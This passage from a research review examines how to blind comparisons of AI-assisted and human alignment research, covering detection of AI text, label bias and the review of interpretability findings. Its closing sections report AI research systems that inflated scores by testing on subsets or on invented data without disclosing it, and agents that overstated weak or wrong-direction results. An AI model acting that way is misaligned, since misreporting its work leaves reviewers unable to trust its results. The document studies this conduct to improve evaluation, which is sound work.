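Most people do worse than the physics reviewers. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones, and concluded that they generally can't do it reliably. Average accuracy was 58% for writing such as application statements, essays and manuscripts. In one study, 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time.

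Ramos's review is probably a little too pessimistic about whether readers can spot AI writing, because it calculates margins of error from the number of readers and ignores how many texts each judged. In one study, two admissions assessors for a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Treating them as two observations gives a range of roughly 33% to 100%, so even a nearly perfect result doesn't clearly beat chance. The review also searched only Scopus, which may miss recent computer science preprints.

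Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found similar results with readers closer to alignment research. They asked 33 people with machine-learning training whether abstracts were written by a person, written by an AI, or written by a person and edited by an AI. The readers were right in 35 of 98 cases, when random guessing would give about 33. They recognised only three of the 33 abstracts that came entirely from AI. Reviewers in a trial of AI assistance would only have to judge whether AI was involved at all. These readers suspected AI in 53% of the abstracts where it was involved and 56% of those where it wasn't.

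At the other extreme, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found five people who were very good at identifying AI-written text. They read 300 non-fiction articles, half of them by AI, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. Four other people, who rarely or never wrote with AI, read the first 60 articles and did no better than chance. The table shows the results for those 60 articles next to those of the other two studies.

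| Study | Readers | What they read | What the AI started from | AI text identified | Human text identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Five who often write with AI | Articles under 1,000 words | Title and subtitle | 93% | 97% |
| Russell and colleagues | Four who don't | The same articles | Title and subtitle | 57% | 48% |
| Liu and colleagues | Four physicists | One-page plans | Title, background and goal | 79% | 72% |
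| Akpinar and colleagues | 33 with machine-learning training | Abstracts | The full paper or its real abstract | 53% | 44% |

How well people detect AI writing clearly depends on the reader, since the two groups in Russell and colleagues' study got different results on the same articles. The people who didn't write with AI were nearly as confident as those who did (4.0 against 4.4 out of 5), so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that they have guessed a text's origin correctly. Knowing how language models work doesn't seem to be enough. Everyone in Akpinar and colleagues' study had used them, and a third claimed in-depth knowledge. The skill seems to come from spending a lot of time writing with AI and editing its prose.

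Russell and colleagues found one very good reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Their results show how good people can be, but other heavy users may not do as well. Alignment researchers read a great deal of model output, so a panel of them would probably include a few good detectors. It would probably also include some poor ones, as the physics panel did.

Longer texts presumably make AI use easier to detect because they contain more clues, but only for reviewers who recognise those clues. Having 2,500 words to judge from helped the surgeons little.

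How much the AI had to invent may matter more, because invented details give a reader who knows the subject something to check. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, the AI summarised or edited real research, so the results and methods in its abstracts came from people. The only clues were in the wording, and readers often misread them. One blamed AI for needlessly complicated phrases in a human abstract, and another credited an AI abstract to a well-educated researcher. By contrast, the physics models had to invent a method and a timeline, and ChatGPT had to invent a whole study for Shcherbiak and colleagues.

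Newer models aren't always harder to detect. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, readers couldn't spot the work of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and already old model. Four of Russell and colleagues' five good readers still did well at detecting articles by o1-pro, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. The fifth had caught at least 87% of the AI articles in every earlier round, but caught only 17% of o1-pro's. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of human writing, and o1-pro used plenty of both. When the team also told o1-pro to avoid the clues the readers had listed, the same reader caught none of its articles.

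This failure did not show in the majority vote, but a blind trial uses each reviewer's scores. Investigators should therefore expect reviewers to differ a lot in what they can detect, and those differences to change when the model does.

The good readers still identified all 60 articles correctly by majority vote after a model had paraphrased the AI ones. They mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations, up from 70% before the paraphrasing. Since ordinary paraphrasing doesn't make an AI text look human, rewriting both the AI and human texts hides their origin only if the human texts end up looking like AI too.

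Warning people also helps them identify AI. In one small study that Ramos covers, people chatting with a partner identified it correctly 85% of the time when warned that it might be an AI, compared with 52% without the warning. A lack of warning may also explain why nobody spotted the two AI proposals at the Fellows Program meeting. A trial of AI assistance can hardly avoid telling reviewers what it is about, so they will probably be more suspicious.

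### When people and AI write together

Apart from Akpinar and colleagues' edited abstracts, these tests compare human work with work by AI alone. In a trial of AI assistance, a researcher is involved in every writeup, which should make the content cues weaker. The brief for the inflation project didn't mention an internship, so the models weren't told that the work had to fit into a few months. A researcher using AI would know this and would presumably fix the timeline. They might also cite their own papers and cut the conference.

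The prose may still look AI-written. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took thousands of peer reviews from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have written them, and had models produce versions with different amounts of AI involvement. They ran these through commercial detectors that label a text as AI, mixed or human. The table shows how often two of the detectors labelled the versions "AI" when they were made with newer models and varied prompts.

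| What the AI did | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Polished a human review | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded a person's main points into a review | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Wrote the whole review from a detailed prompt | 99.3% | 95.8% |

The detectors respond to who wrote the sentences, so they hardly distinguish between a review that a model expanded from a person's points and one that a model wrote alone, even though a person made the judgements in the first. If a researcher had a good idea and let a model write it up, the paper would therefore look much like a model's own work, and human reviewers who rely on wording would probably make the same mistake.

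The detectors also give different results on lightly edited text. Pangram classified 75% of the polished reviews as human, while GPTZero classified only 10.5% as human and most of the rest as mixed. If a trial lets its unassisted group polish their prose with AI, it could appear that most of the group followed the rules or that almost nobody did, depending on the detector.

Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new points to a review when asked only to improve the writing. This happened more often when the model also had the paper under review, when nobody told it to preserve the content, and when the word limit was longer than the draft. The same could happen when investigators use a model to rewrite all the proposals in one style. It would be safer to give the model only the proposal, tell it to add nothing, and check any version that is much longer than the original.

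The best direct evidence on assisted proposals comes from the student experiment by Chen, Pradhan and colleagues. For each of 1,000 published papers, GPT-4.1 described the paper's real method and made up another from the research question alone. The team trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of description apart. They had the same model write both so that the classifier would have to learn differences in substance rather than wording.

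Chen, Pradhan and colleagues then tested the trained classifier on the 70 student proposals, in their original form and in a "unified" form. They don't define "unified", but it presumably means rewritten in a common style. The classifier was right on 67.1% of the originals and 65.7% of the unified versions, a difference of one proposal. Accuracy fell much more for models without the training. GPT-4.1 fell from 67.1% to 60.0%, and the untrained version of the classifier fell from 64.3% to 47.1%, no better than guessing. These results are what one would expect if unifying the text removes surface cues and leaves the content.

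The classifier's score of 66% on 70 proposals is compatible with a true rate of roughly 55% to 77%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each team wrote two proposals. The classifier may also have relied partly on topic, since its input included the research question and the AI teams and human teams nearly always had different questions. The result still suggests that AI-assisted work is harder to recognise than work by AI alone, but nobody has tested this with human reviewers on the same proposals.

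It is also less clear what reviewers of assisted work should guess, because "Did an AI write this?" has no good yes-or-no answer when a researcher had the idea and a model wrote the sentences. *Frontier models need only one text* avoids this problem by testing every combination of human or AI prose with human or AI ideas. Reviewers could likewise answer one question about the wording and another about the ideas. If a model has already rewritten every proposal, only the question about the ideas is useful.

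## What happens to scores when the blind fails, and how to limit the damage

A reviewer who correctly guesses that a researcher used AI may still score the work fairly. A failed blind distorts a comparison only if reviewers' beliefs about AI use change their scores. Researchers measure this label effect by giving different readers the same text with different labels stating who or what produced it. Any reliable difference in ratings then comes from the label.

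### How much a label changes a rating

Nobody appears to have tested how ratings of an alignment proposal change when only its statement about AI use changes. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) say they know of no such study with human reviewers, on any kind of paper. They tested AI reviewers instead. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires authors to state how they used AI, and replaced only that statement. Six AI reviewers rated the versions from 0 to 10, though two of them did not rate the versions with statements about code and research help. The table shows how far average ratings moved compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

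| What the statement said AI did | Change in rating, lowest to highest across reviewers |
|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Wrote code | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Helped with design and analysis | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Planned and ran the experiments as an agent | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 |

Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not produce statistically significant changes in scores, and the data rule out a penalty of more than about 0.2 points. Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower scores when told that an agent had run the experiments, and all six did when told that AI had done everything. That last statement is also the only one about AI use in which the authors don't take responsibility for the paper, so part of its penalty may have little to do with AI.

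Even fairly small penalties can change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, then added a disclosure to one accepted paper at a time saying that an agent had done the work. Reviewers with significant penalties rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of these papers than when they reviewed them again without the disclosure. A trial that counts how many proposals score above a threshold could be similarly sensitive.

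The agent penalty was smaller for all five language models when they wrote a review before giving a rating. (The sixth reviewer returns only probabilities.) One model's penalty for papers written entirely by AI fell from 4.12 points to 0.51. The study doesn't test whether these differences are reliable, and human reviewers may not behave the same way, but asking reviewers to write their reasons before scoring takes little effort.

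The evidence on human readers is mixed. Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, ran one of the better-designed experiments, with 366 people in 11 countries who use food-policy research in their work. Each read a blog post about a study, written by either a researcher or GPT-4. Regardless of the true author, half were told that researchers had generated the post with AI and checked it, and half that researchers had written it. Labelling a human post as AI-generated made no significant difference to its quality ratings. AI posts labelled as human-written were rated lowest, 5% to 6% below human posts, and labelling them correctly roughly cancelled this deficit, but both effects were only marginally significant.

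In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) asked 60 master's students in translation to score and correct two translations. Half the students saw each translation correctly labelled as human or AI, and half saw the labels swapped. The students scored text labelled as AI more conservatively and corrected it more heavily, even when the translations were equally good. Hazra and colleagues also describe experiments by Fiedler and Döpke on German theses, in which evaluators favoured text labelled as human over the same text labelled as AI, even when the label was wrong.

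Other experiments found that AI labels had little or no effect on average ratings. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 383 readers learned that a text came from AI and 391 got no information about its source. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any of five ratings, and the largest gap was in trustworthiness (5.21 against 5.38, p = 0.06). *Know Your Author* (2026) reports no reliable effect on ratings of short stories, although 14% of the readers couldn't recall the label. In that study, people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend stories labelled as AI, while people who liked it showed little or no penalty.

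That split matters for a small panel, because opposite prejudices may cancel out across several hundred readers but needn't across four safety researchers. Experience with AI may matter too. In the study by Keenan and colleagues, people who had never used AI rated posts about half a point lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the posts were labelled as AI-written. Alignment researchers use AI constantly, so they may penalise it less than most people do, though some hold strong views about it.

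The label effect can also favour AI. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment on machine-learning abstracts, 36 further readers learned how much AI had contributed to each abstract, while the 33 described earlier had to guess. When choosing between three versions of the same abstract, 55% of the informed readers picked the one written by a person and edited by AI, but those who had to guess showed no significant preference. If reviewers think a researcher working with AI is the best combination, a failed blind would make AI assistance look better than it is.

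Two further findings suggest that labels will matter more in a trial than in many of these experiments. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles. Calling a profile AI-written lowered readers' trust only when they believed that some of the profiles were written by people and others by AI. Reviewers in a trial of AI assistance know that they are seeing a mixture. In a separate experiment on warning labels, unlabelled items gained credibility when only some items carried a warning. An investigator who tells reviewers where some proposals came from should therefore tell them where every proposal came from.

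### Measuring how well reviewers guessed

Medical researchers often ask patients at the end of a trial whether they think they got the drug or the placebo. Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed an index in 2004 that turns the answers into one number for each group:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

It is 0 when people guess at random, 1 when everyone is right and −1 when everyone is wrong. If people have to choose an answer, it becomes 2p − 1, where p is the share of correct guesses. The reviewers of the physics plans in the study by Liu and colleagues had only two options, "human" and "AI". They correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, so

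AI plans: 2 × 0.79 − 1 = 0.58

human plans: 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44

The 0.58 could mean that reviewers recognised 58% of the AI plans and guessed at random on the other 42%. They would then identify 79% of the AI plans correctly (58% plus half of 42%). But some reviewers were probably fairly sure about many plans and others about only a few.

*Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing. A chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, counts anything up to 0.30 as successful blinding. Both physics values are above both limits, but these cut-offs are only conventions. The value for the human plans is also very uncertain, because it rests on 32 guesses, four for each of eight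 plans. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.13 to 0.75, while the interval for the AI plans, with 96 guesses, is about 0.42 to 0.75. Both intervals would be wider if they accounted for the same four people making all the guesses.

The index needs to be calculated separately for each group because reviewers may favour one guess. A reviewer who guesses "AI" for every plan scores 1 on the AI plans and −1 on the human ones without having recognised anything. Drug trials show a similar pattern, which researchers call wishful thinking, when most patients in both groups believe they got the real treatment.

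Offering a "don't know" option can make a blind look better than it is. Suppose the physics reviewers had been able to opt out and had done so on the 40 AI plans they were least sure of, 30 of which they would have guessed correctly. They would then have made 46 right guesses and 10 wrong ones, and the index would be (46 − 10) / 96 = 0.38 instead of 0.58, although they knew just as much. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* recommends leaving the option out, because how many people choose it depends heavily on the wording of the question. In two trials that the paper considers about equally well blinded, 60% and 99% of patients chose it. Investigators can require a guess and ask separately how confident the reviewer is.

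The index measures how well reviewers guessed, and the label effect measures how much a guess matters. The bias in a comparison depends on both:

bias = label effect × (share of AI work that reviewers call AI − share of human work that they call AI)

For the physics plans, the term in brackets is 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51, which is also the average of the two indices. If believing that a plan came from AI lowered its score by half a point out of five, the AI plans would lose about a quarter of a point relative to the human ones. If reviewers guess at random, the bias is zero even when they are very prejudiced, because the prejudice affects both groups equally. It is also zero when reviewers guess perfectly but their guesses don't affect their scores. The formula assumes that believing work came from AI lowers its score by the same amount whichever group it came from. Keenan and colleagues found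 hints that this isn't true, so the result is only a rough guide.

### Why adjusting for guesses can mislead

An investigator who has collected scores and guesses could try to estimate the label effect by comparing the scores of work that reviewers took for AI with those of work they took for human. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for such an estimate and shows why it might be wrong.

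In one study, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated answers to readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper. Each letter had one answer from an expert and one from GPT-4, and the clinicians guessed who had written each. They guessed right 45% of the time, no better than chance, but their scores depended strongly on their guesses.

| Average score out of 5 | Scientific quality | Emotional empathy |
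|---|---|---|
| Actually from AI | 3.46 | 3.45 |
| Actually from an expert | 3.21 | 3.05 |
| Believed to be from AI | 2.93 | 2.42 |
| Believed to be from an expert | 3.75 | 4.12 |

Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts, but the clinicians may instead have first decided which answer was better and then concluded that the expert wrote it. Either explanation would produce the same table. The second inference would be reasonable for a clinician who believes that experts write better advice than chatbots, even though that belief was wrong for these letters.

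*When ELIZA meets therapists* reports the same pattern for responses in therapy.

| Average rating | Believed to be a therapist's | Believed to be ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| A therapist wrote it | 28.80 | 22.74 |

The lowest ratings went to therapists' responses that people had mistaken for ChatGPT's. Prejudice against AI can't explain why these scored lower than ChatGPT responses that people had correctly identified. Most likely, people mistook the therapists' weaker responses for ChatGPT's, which would mean that quality influenced their guesses.

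*Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* provides more direct evidence of this. Many of the experts who guessed authorship wrong told interviewers that they had underestimated the students or overestimated ChatGPT. They had evidently used an essay's quality as a clue to its author. Akpinar and colleagues also concede that their readers may have inferred authorship from quality, rather than the other way round.

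A made-up example shows what adjustment does in that case. Suppose AI help improves proposals, so that 60 of 100 assisted proposals are strong, compared with 40 of 100 unassisted ones. The rest are weak. Reviewers have no prejudice and correctly give strong proposals a 4 and weak ones a 2. But they associate AI with polished, competent work, so they guess "AI" for 80% of the strong proposals and 20% of the weak ones, whether or not AI was used.

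| | Assisted | Unassisted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Proposals they think are assisted | 3.71 | 3.45 | 0.26 |
| Proposals they think are unassisted | 2.55 | 2.29 | 0.26 |

The true benefit of AI assistance here is 0.40. An investigator who compares only proposals with the same guess gets 0.26, which underestimates the benefit by about a third, because the comparison corrects for a bias that doesn't exist. The underestimate is the same if reviewers associate AI with weak work. The blinding index would not help, since it is 0.12 for both groups, which would be interpreted as random guessing.

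Medical researchers have disagreed for years about whether trials should test their blinding. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* argues that they should, because testing lets investigators assess something that drives placebo effects, and that the test should be planned before the trial starts. It also acknowledges that there is no established way to ask people which treatment they think was given, or to analyse their answers. David Sackett, a founder of evidence-based medicine, argued in 2007 that such tests can't separate a broken blind from patients' hunches about whether the treatment works. Patients who get better tend to guess that they had the drug, so a drug that works will produce correct guesses even if the blind was perfect. CONSORT, the main reporting standard for trials, dropped its request for tests of blinding in 2010, partly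 for this reason.

Drug trials can reduce the problem by asking patients to guess their treatment early, before it has had time to work. Reviewers form an opinion about quality as they read, so there is no equivalent moment. If they guess before scoring, as the physicists did, and as the eight urologists judging 60 abstracts did in *Confidence without consensus?*, the guess may influence the score. If they score first, the score may influence the guess, which is less serious because the purpose of the trial is to collect the scores.

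Asking reviewers to guess the source may also change how they read. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers who had to guess looked for errors and telltale phrases, while readers who knew the source wrote more about evidence and results. This finding comes from a qualitative analysis of their comments, done largely by Claude, so it is suggestive at best. It is still a good reason not to tell reviewers they will be asked to guess until they have submitted every score.

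Reviewers' guesses can still be used to calculate how large a label effect would be needed to produce the whole lead. Suppose that assisted proposals score 0.4 points higher, and that reviewers call 65% of the assisted proposals AI-assisted but only 35% of the unassisted ones. By the formula above, the label effect would have to be 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.3 points in favour of AI. Most experiments with randomly assigned labels found much smaller effects, usually against AI, so a bias this large is unlikely. A lead of 0.05 points would need a label effect of only 0.17, which is quite plausible. If guesses partly track quality, some of the 30-percentage-point gap in guesses may exist because the assisted proposals are better. The test would then overstate the bias, which is safer than understating it.

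The same confusion affects evidence from real peer review. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, 2026) found that papers written with AI help get lower scores on average. Reviewers may be penalising AI prose, or weaker authors may rely on AI more. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary of the results, human reviewers gave lower scores to weak papers with detectable AI text but not to strong ones, which is hard to reconcile with a uniform prejudice against AI.

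### Disguising the writeups

The simplest way to make recognition harder is to use a shared template with a word limit. It removes clues from layout and length, and because authors do their own cutting, nobody else changes their meaning. But reviewers still identified about three-quarters of the physics plans, which all followed a template.

Having one model rewrite every writeup, as the Stanford team did, also disguises the prose. It can't hide clues in the content, such as an implausible timeline, and it can change the meaning. For example, a researcher might write that an experiment on a model's activations "is consistent with" the model still holding the right belief. If the rewrite changes this to "shows", reviewers will rightly mark down an overclaim the researcher never made. Akpinar and colleagues cite research by Peters and Chin-Yee in which language models summarising scientific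 texts tended to exaggerate and overgeneralise. Investigators can let authors correct the rewritten versions, but only to restore lost meaning and not their own style.

Rewriting proposals with a model also gives AI help to the people who were supposed to work without it. The rewritten passages that experts found clearer in Miletić and Falk's study came from prompts that the researchers' colleagues and students already used, such as requests to polish the text or improve its coherence. A model that rewrites a whole proposal could also put a muddled argument in a sensible order. Assisted proposals have probably had this help already, so they have less to gain. This narrows the gap between the groups and makes AI look less useful than it is. A prompt that asks for plain sentences in the original order, and doesn't mention quality, should limit this effect.

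Any gain in clarity also disappears, even though clearer writing was AI's main contribution in the trial by Ratkovic and colleagues. This loss matters because other researchers can use a clear proposal more easily and are less likely to misread it.

AI may also make some things worse, and rewriting won't hide those. In *The great AI witch hunt*, 17 experienced reviewers in human–computer interaction compared snippets of research writing. The snippets AI had worked on were more readable but often lacked research details and the authors' own reflections. A rewrite would make the unassisted texts as readable but couldn't restore the details missing from the assisted ones, so the comparison would include the harm AI had done but not the benefit.

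A human editor can ask an author what a sentence means, and is less likely to introduce AI phrasing. In the Swedish newspaper study, researchers edited GPT-4's answers by hand, removing signs such as bullet points, and the clinicians couldn't tell them from the experts' answers. But the researchers edited only the AI's answers, so the clinicians were rating AI with a little human help. An editor should work on both groups without knowing which is which, but may still recognise AI prose and treat it differently. If there are several editors, each should get the same mix of assisted and unassisted work, because their own styles will show. Editing is slow, and it gives the unassisted group help that it wouldn't normally have.

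Investigators could replace nearly all of the prose with a structured summary. For an interpretability finding, the authors would list each claim, the evidence for it, the main rival explanation and the result that rules it out. Such a list leaves little room for a recognisable style and makes a missing control easy to see. The authors should fill it in themselves, since a model might exaggerate the claims and an investigator might misunderstand them. The format works poorly for conceptual research, such as an argument about why a deceptive model might behave well during training. The value of that kind of work lies in how the steps connect, which a list of claims leaves out. Nobody appears to have tested whether these summaries hide where the work came from.

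### Assigning false labels at random

Investigators can label writeups at random, tossing a coin to decide whether to tell reviewers that a writeup was made with AI or without it. The label then has no connection with quality, so the difference in scores between the two labels measures the label's effect without the confounding that affects reviewers' guesses. Assisted and unassisted writeups get each label equally often, so if reviewers believe the labels, their prejudice cancels out when the two groups are compared.

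This works only if labels vary independently of the true source. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that many experiments on AI labels use only human-made items, so they can measure the effect of the label but not of the source. The design by Keenan and colleagues includes all four combinations of label and source, so it measures both.

One objection to using false labels about AI use is that it involves lying to reviewers. Keenan and colleagues had ethical approval and told their readers the truth afterwards, which may be enough for an online survey. But alignment is a small field, and researchers who have been lied to once may refuse to review again or may doubt what the next investigators tell them. An attentive reviewer may also disbelieve a "no AI" label on a proposal that reads like a chatbot's, and then doubt every other label. Investigators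 would also need more reviews, because they would be estimating two effects instead of one.

A more honest version reveals the true origin to a random half of the reviewers and tells the other half nothing. If the gap between assisted and unassisted work is much the same in both halves, knowing the origin matters little, and a leaky blind has probably done little harm. If the gap changes, the investigators can tell the direction of the bias and roughly estimate its size. They could also use random labels only in a pilot, on old proposals from outside the trial, and apply the result to the main study. The pilot still requires some deception, but the main study's scores are collected without it.

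### Judging the content or the whole document

The right choice depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If a laboratory is deciding whether to let AI choose its research directions, the score should measure the quality of the ideas, and differences in prose should not affect it. Clearer prose should count when a research manager is deciding whether to pay for an AI assistant, because the manager wants to know whether the team's documents get better.

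| Method | What it disguises | Main cost | Suits a judgement of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared template and word limit | Layout and length | Leaves the prose recognisable | The whole document |
| One model rewrites everything | Layout and prose | Can change the content, helps the unassisted group, removes gains in clarity | Content |
| A human editor | Layout and some of the prose | Slow, and still helps the unassisted group | Content, when exact wording matters |
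| Claim-and-evidence summary | Nearly all the prose | Loses the thread of an argument | Content of empirical findings |
| Random labels | Nothing, but measures the label effect | Deceives reviewers and needs more reviews | Either |

When reviewers score whole documents, they will recognise some of the assisted work. Researchers can still use a template, collect scores before asking reviewers to guess which work was assisted, and calculate how much believing a document was assisted would have to change its score to explain the result. Rewriting the documents would strengthen the blind, but the scores would no longer measure the originals.

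When reviewers judge content, a model should normally rewrite every writeup first. Reviewers can score the rewritten versions for importance, soundness and novelty, but not for clarity, because a clarity score would measure the model's writing. If clarity matters too, a separate panel can score it on the originals.

Investigators can also have two panels score every proposal, one reading the originals and the other the rewritten versions, but a difference between the panels is hard to interpret. Suppose that assisted proposals lead by 0.4 points on the originals and 0.2 on the rewritten versions. The 0.2 difference could be the value of clearer writing, a bias in favour of AI prose that disappeared once reviewers stopped recognising it, or damage that the rewriting model did to the assisted proposals. Random labels on the originals would help to separate the bias from the clarity, and having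 authors check the rewritten versions would catch most of the damage. Without these steps, investigators can conclude at most that the 0.2 lead on the rewritten versions doesn't depend on the original wording.

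## Interpretability findings and tests with known answers

Reviewers of an interpretability finding have more evidence to judge than reviewers of a proposal, because somebody has already run the experiments and the reviewers can often rerun them. But the code and logs they need for a thorough check are also the material most likely to show that an AI did the work.

### What a finding claims

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on a common interpretability task, finding the internal feature of a model that corresponds to a given concept. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many signals, ideally with one meaning each. For a clinical concept, an agent running on GLM-5.2 picked feature 53882 in layer 20 of Google's Gemma. When asked to introduce itself, Gemma normally says it is an AI assistant. When the researchers strengthened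 this feature (a technique called steering), Gemma introduced itself as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

A finding like this usually involves two claims, that the feature represents a concept and that it causes a behaviour. If the first is true, the feature should be active only when the concept comes up. If the second is true, changing the feature should change the model's output. The patient's introduction is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but weaker evidence about what it represents. The feature could represent illness, hospital paperwork or the way doctors describe a patient, and the answer might look much the same. Telling these apart takes more examples, such as a patient describing an illness in everyday language.

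The benchmark also steers Gemma with random features, and none of these produced anything related to the target concept, so the medical answer wasn't just an effect of disturbing the model. It is harder to tell whether the agent found the right feature. On 13 of the tasks, every agent picked a different feature from the human expert's in at least one run, and more than one feature may work. A reviewer who graded the agents by their agreement with the expert could therefore mark down a good answer.

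### What reviewers need to see

Reviewers first need to know which inputs an interpretability claim covers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Earlier researchers had labelled it a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. An AI agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may still be right for the prompts in the original study, but a reviewer who sees only those prompts would accept a broader claim than the evidence supports.

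How a researcher chose the examples matters for the same reason. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. In one, an agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation score of 0.66 for the circuit it had identified, a group of components that together perform the task. A rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so in its report. That choice didn't inflate the score, but a similar undisclosed choice might inflate the score in another project.

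Intervention results need a baseline. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit a model uses for unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In a third project, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although its circuit preserved −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning its effect was slightly in the wrong direction.

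Checking the code can also show that a criticism is unfounded. An expert criticised one agent for switching models without justification, but the code showed that it switched only when the first model failed to load.

The table lists these materials and how likely each is to reveal AI use. The last column is a judgement, since there don't seem to be any experiments on which parts of an interpretability finding reveal its source.

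| What reviewers need | What it can expose | Could it reveal AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim and the inputs it covers | A label that fits only some inputs | Through the wording, which a rewrite can disguise |
| How the researcher chose the examples | Results from a convenient subset | Somewhat, if an AI wrote the test prompts |
| Intervention results | An effect that is tiny or in the wrong direction | Hardly, unless there are implausibly many experiments |
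| Baselines | Random changes that do just as much | Hardly |
| Code and logs | Differences between the report and what actually ran | Often from the code, and almost always from the logs |

Agents have coding habits that a reviewer may recognise. Bai and colleagues noticed that agents tend to copy the same block of code for each new input, where a programmer would write one reusable function. The human projects also had telltale flaws, such as missing scripts and a notebook that wouldn't open because of an unclosed bracket.

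Withholding the code would protect the blinding, but it would also hide many errors. Bai and colleagues built an AI checker that reads each report, runs the code and tries to reproduce the results. Its agreement with human experts fell from more than 80% to about 45% when it couldn't open or run the code.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found more direct evidence that AI-written papers can leave out the information reviewers most need. They gave two automated research systems datasets in which they had deliberately made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong. With 30% wrong, an honest method can't be expected to score much above 70%. One run reached 71% by testing on only part of the data, and another used a dataset the system had made up. Neither paper disclosed what the system had done. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026),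 audits of Luo's balanced set of cases were right 53.7% of the time when they used only the manuscripts, and 81.5% when they also used the records of the work. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

As a compromise, someone outside the panel could run the code and give reviewers a short report on what it does, in the same format for every finding. This hides the coding style, but the panel must then rely on one person's check.

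### How experts have rated AI-produced findings

No published study appears to have blindly compared interpretability findings by people and by AI. The closest is a blind comparison of AI methods in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Three experts on language models that play the negotiation game Diplomacy rated 54 machine-generated hypotheses in random order, without seeing which method had produced each one. They answered yes or no to whether they could easily apply each hypothesis to new examples and whether they would want to explore it further. Hypotheses based on groups of related features did much better than those based on single features, and those from a language model's summaries also did well.

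Hiding the source is easy when each finding is a short hypothesis. But the experts judged whether the hypotheses were clear and interesting, not whether they were true, and none of the hypotheses came from a person.

Bai and colleagues asked experts for a much more thorough check. One of three experts examined each project using its code and a checklist, which took 2.2 hours on average. The experts recorded 87 failures. The AI checker found 67 of these and reported 51 others. If all 51 are real, the experts caught at most 87 of 138 problems, or 63%.

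That figure depends on the checker being right. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they also co-wrote the paper, and the checker counted a failure if any one of its three runs found it. Bai and colleagues also don't mention hiding whether a person or an agent had done a project. Still, the experts caught problems the checker missed. In a project on how models handle multilingual instructions, an expert noticed that a figure of +0.13, presented as an average for the whole task, came from the translation part alone.

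*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) also had two researchers review agents' attempts at questions they had already studied in their own AI papers. They scored the attempts 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. A blind reviewer could have caught that too. Both reviewers also disliked the prose, which David Africa called "dense and heavily hedged". They were judging against their own papers and knew that agents had done the work, so the scores are weak evidence of how a blind panel would have ranked it.

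Haklay and colleagues show that comparing an agent's findings with published ones, an apparent alternative to such opinions, has its own problems. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, analysed six circuits that researchers had already explained, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But Claude could recite one of those circuits from memory, including the exact attention heads. To see whether the agent relied on its experiments, the team gradually replaced the results it received with scrambled ones. Performance held up until about 70% of the signal had been replaced with noise, then dropped sharply. The agent clearly used its experimental results, but how much it relied on them is unclear.

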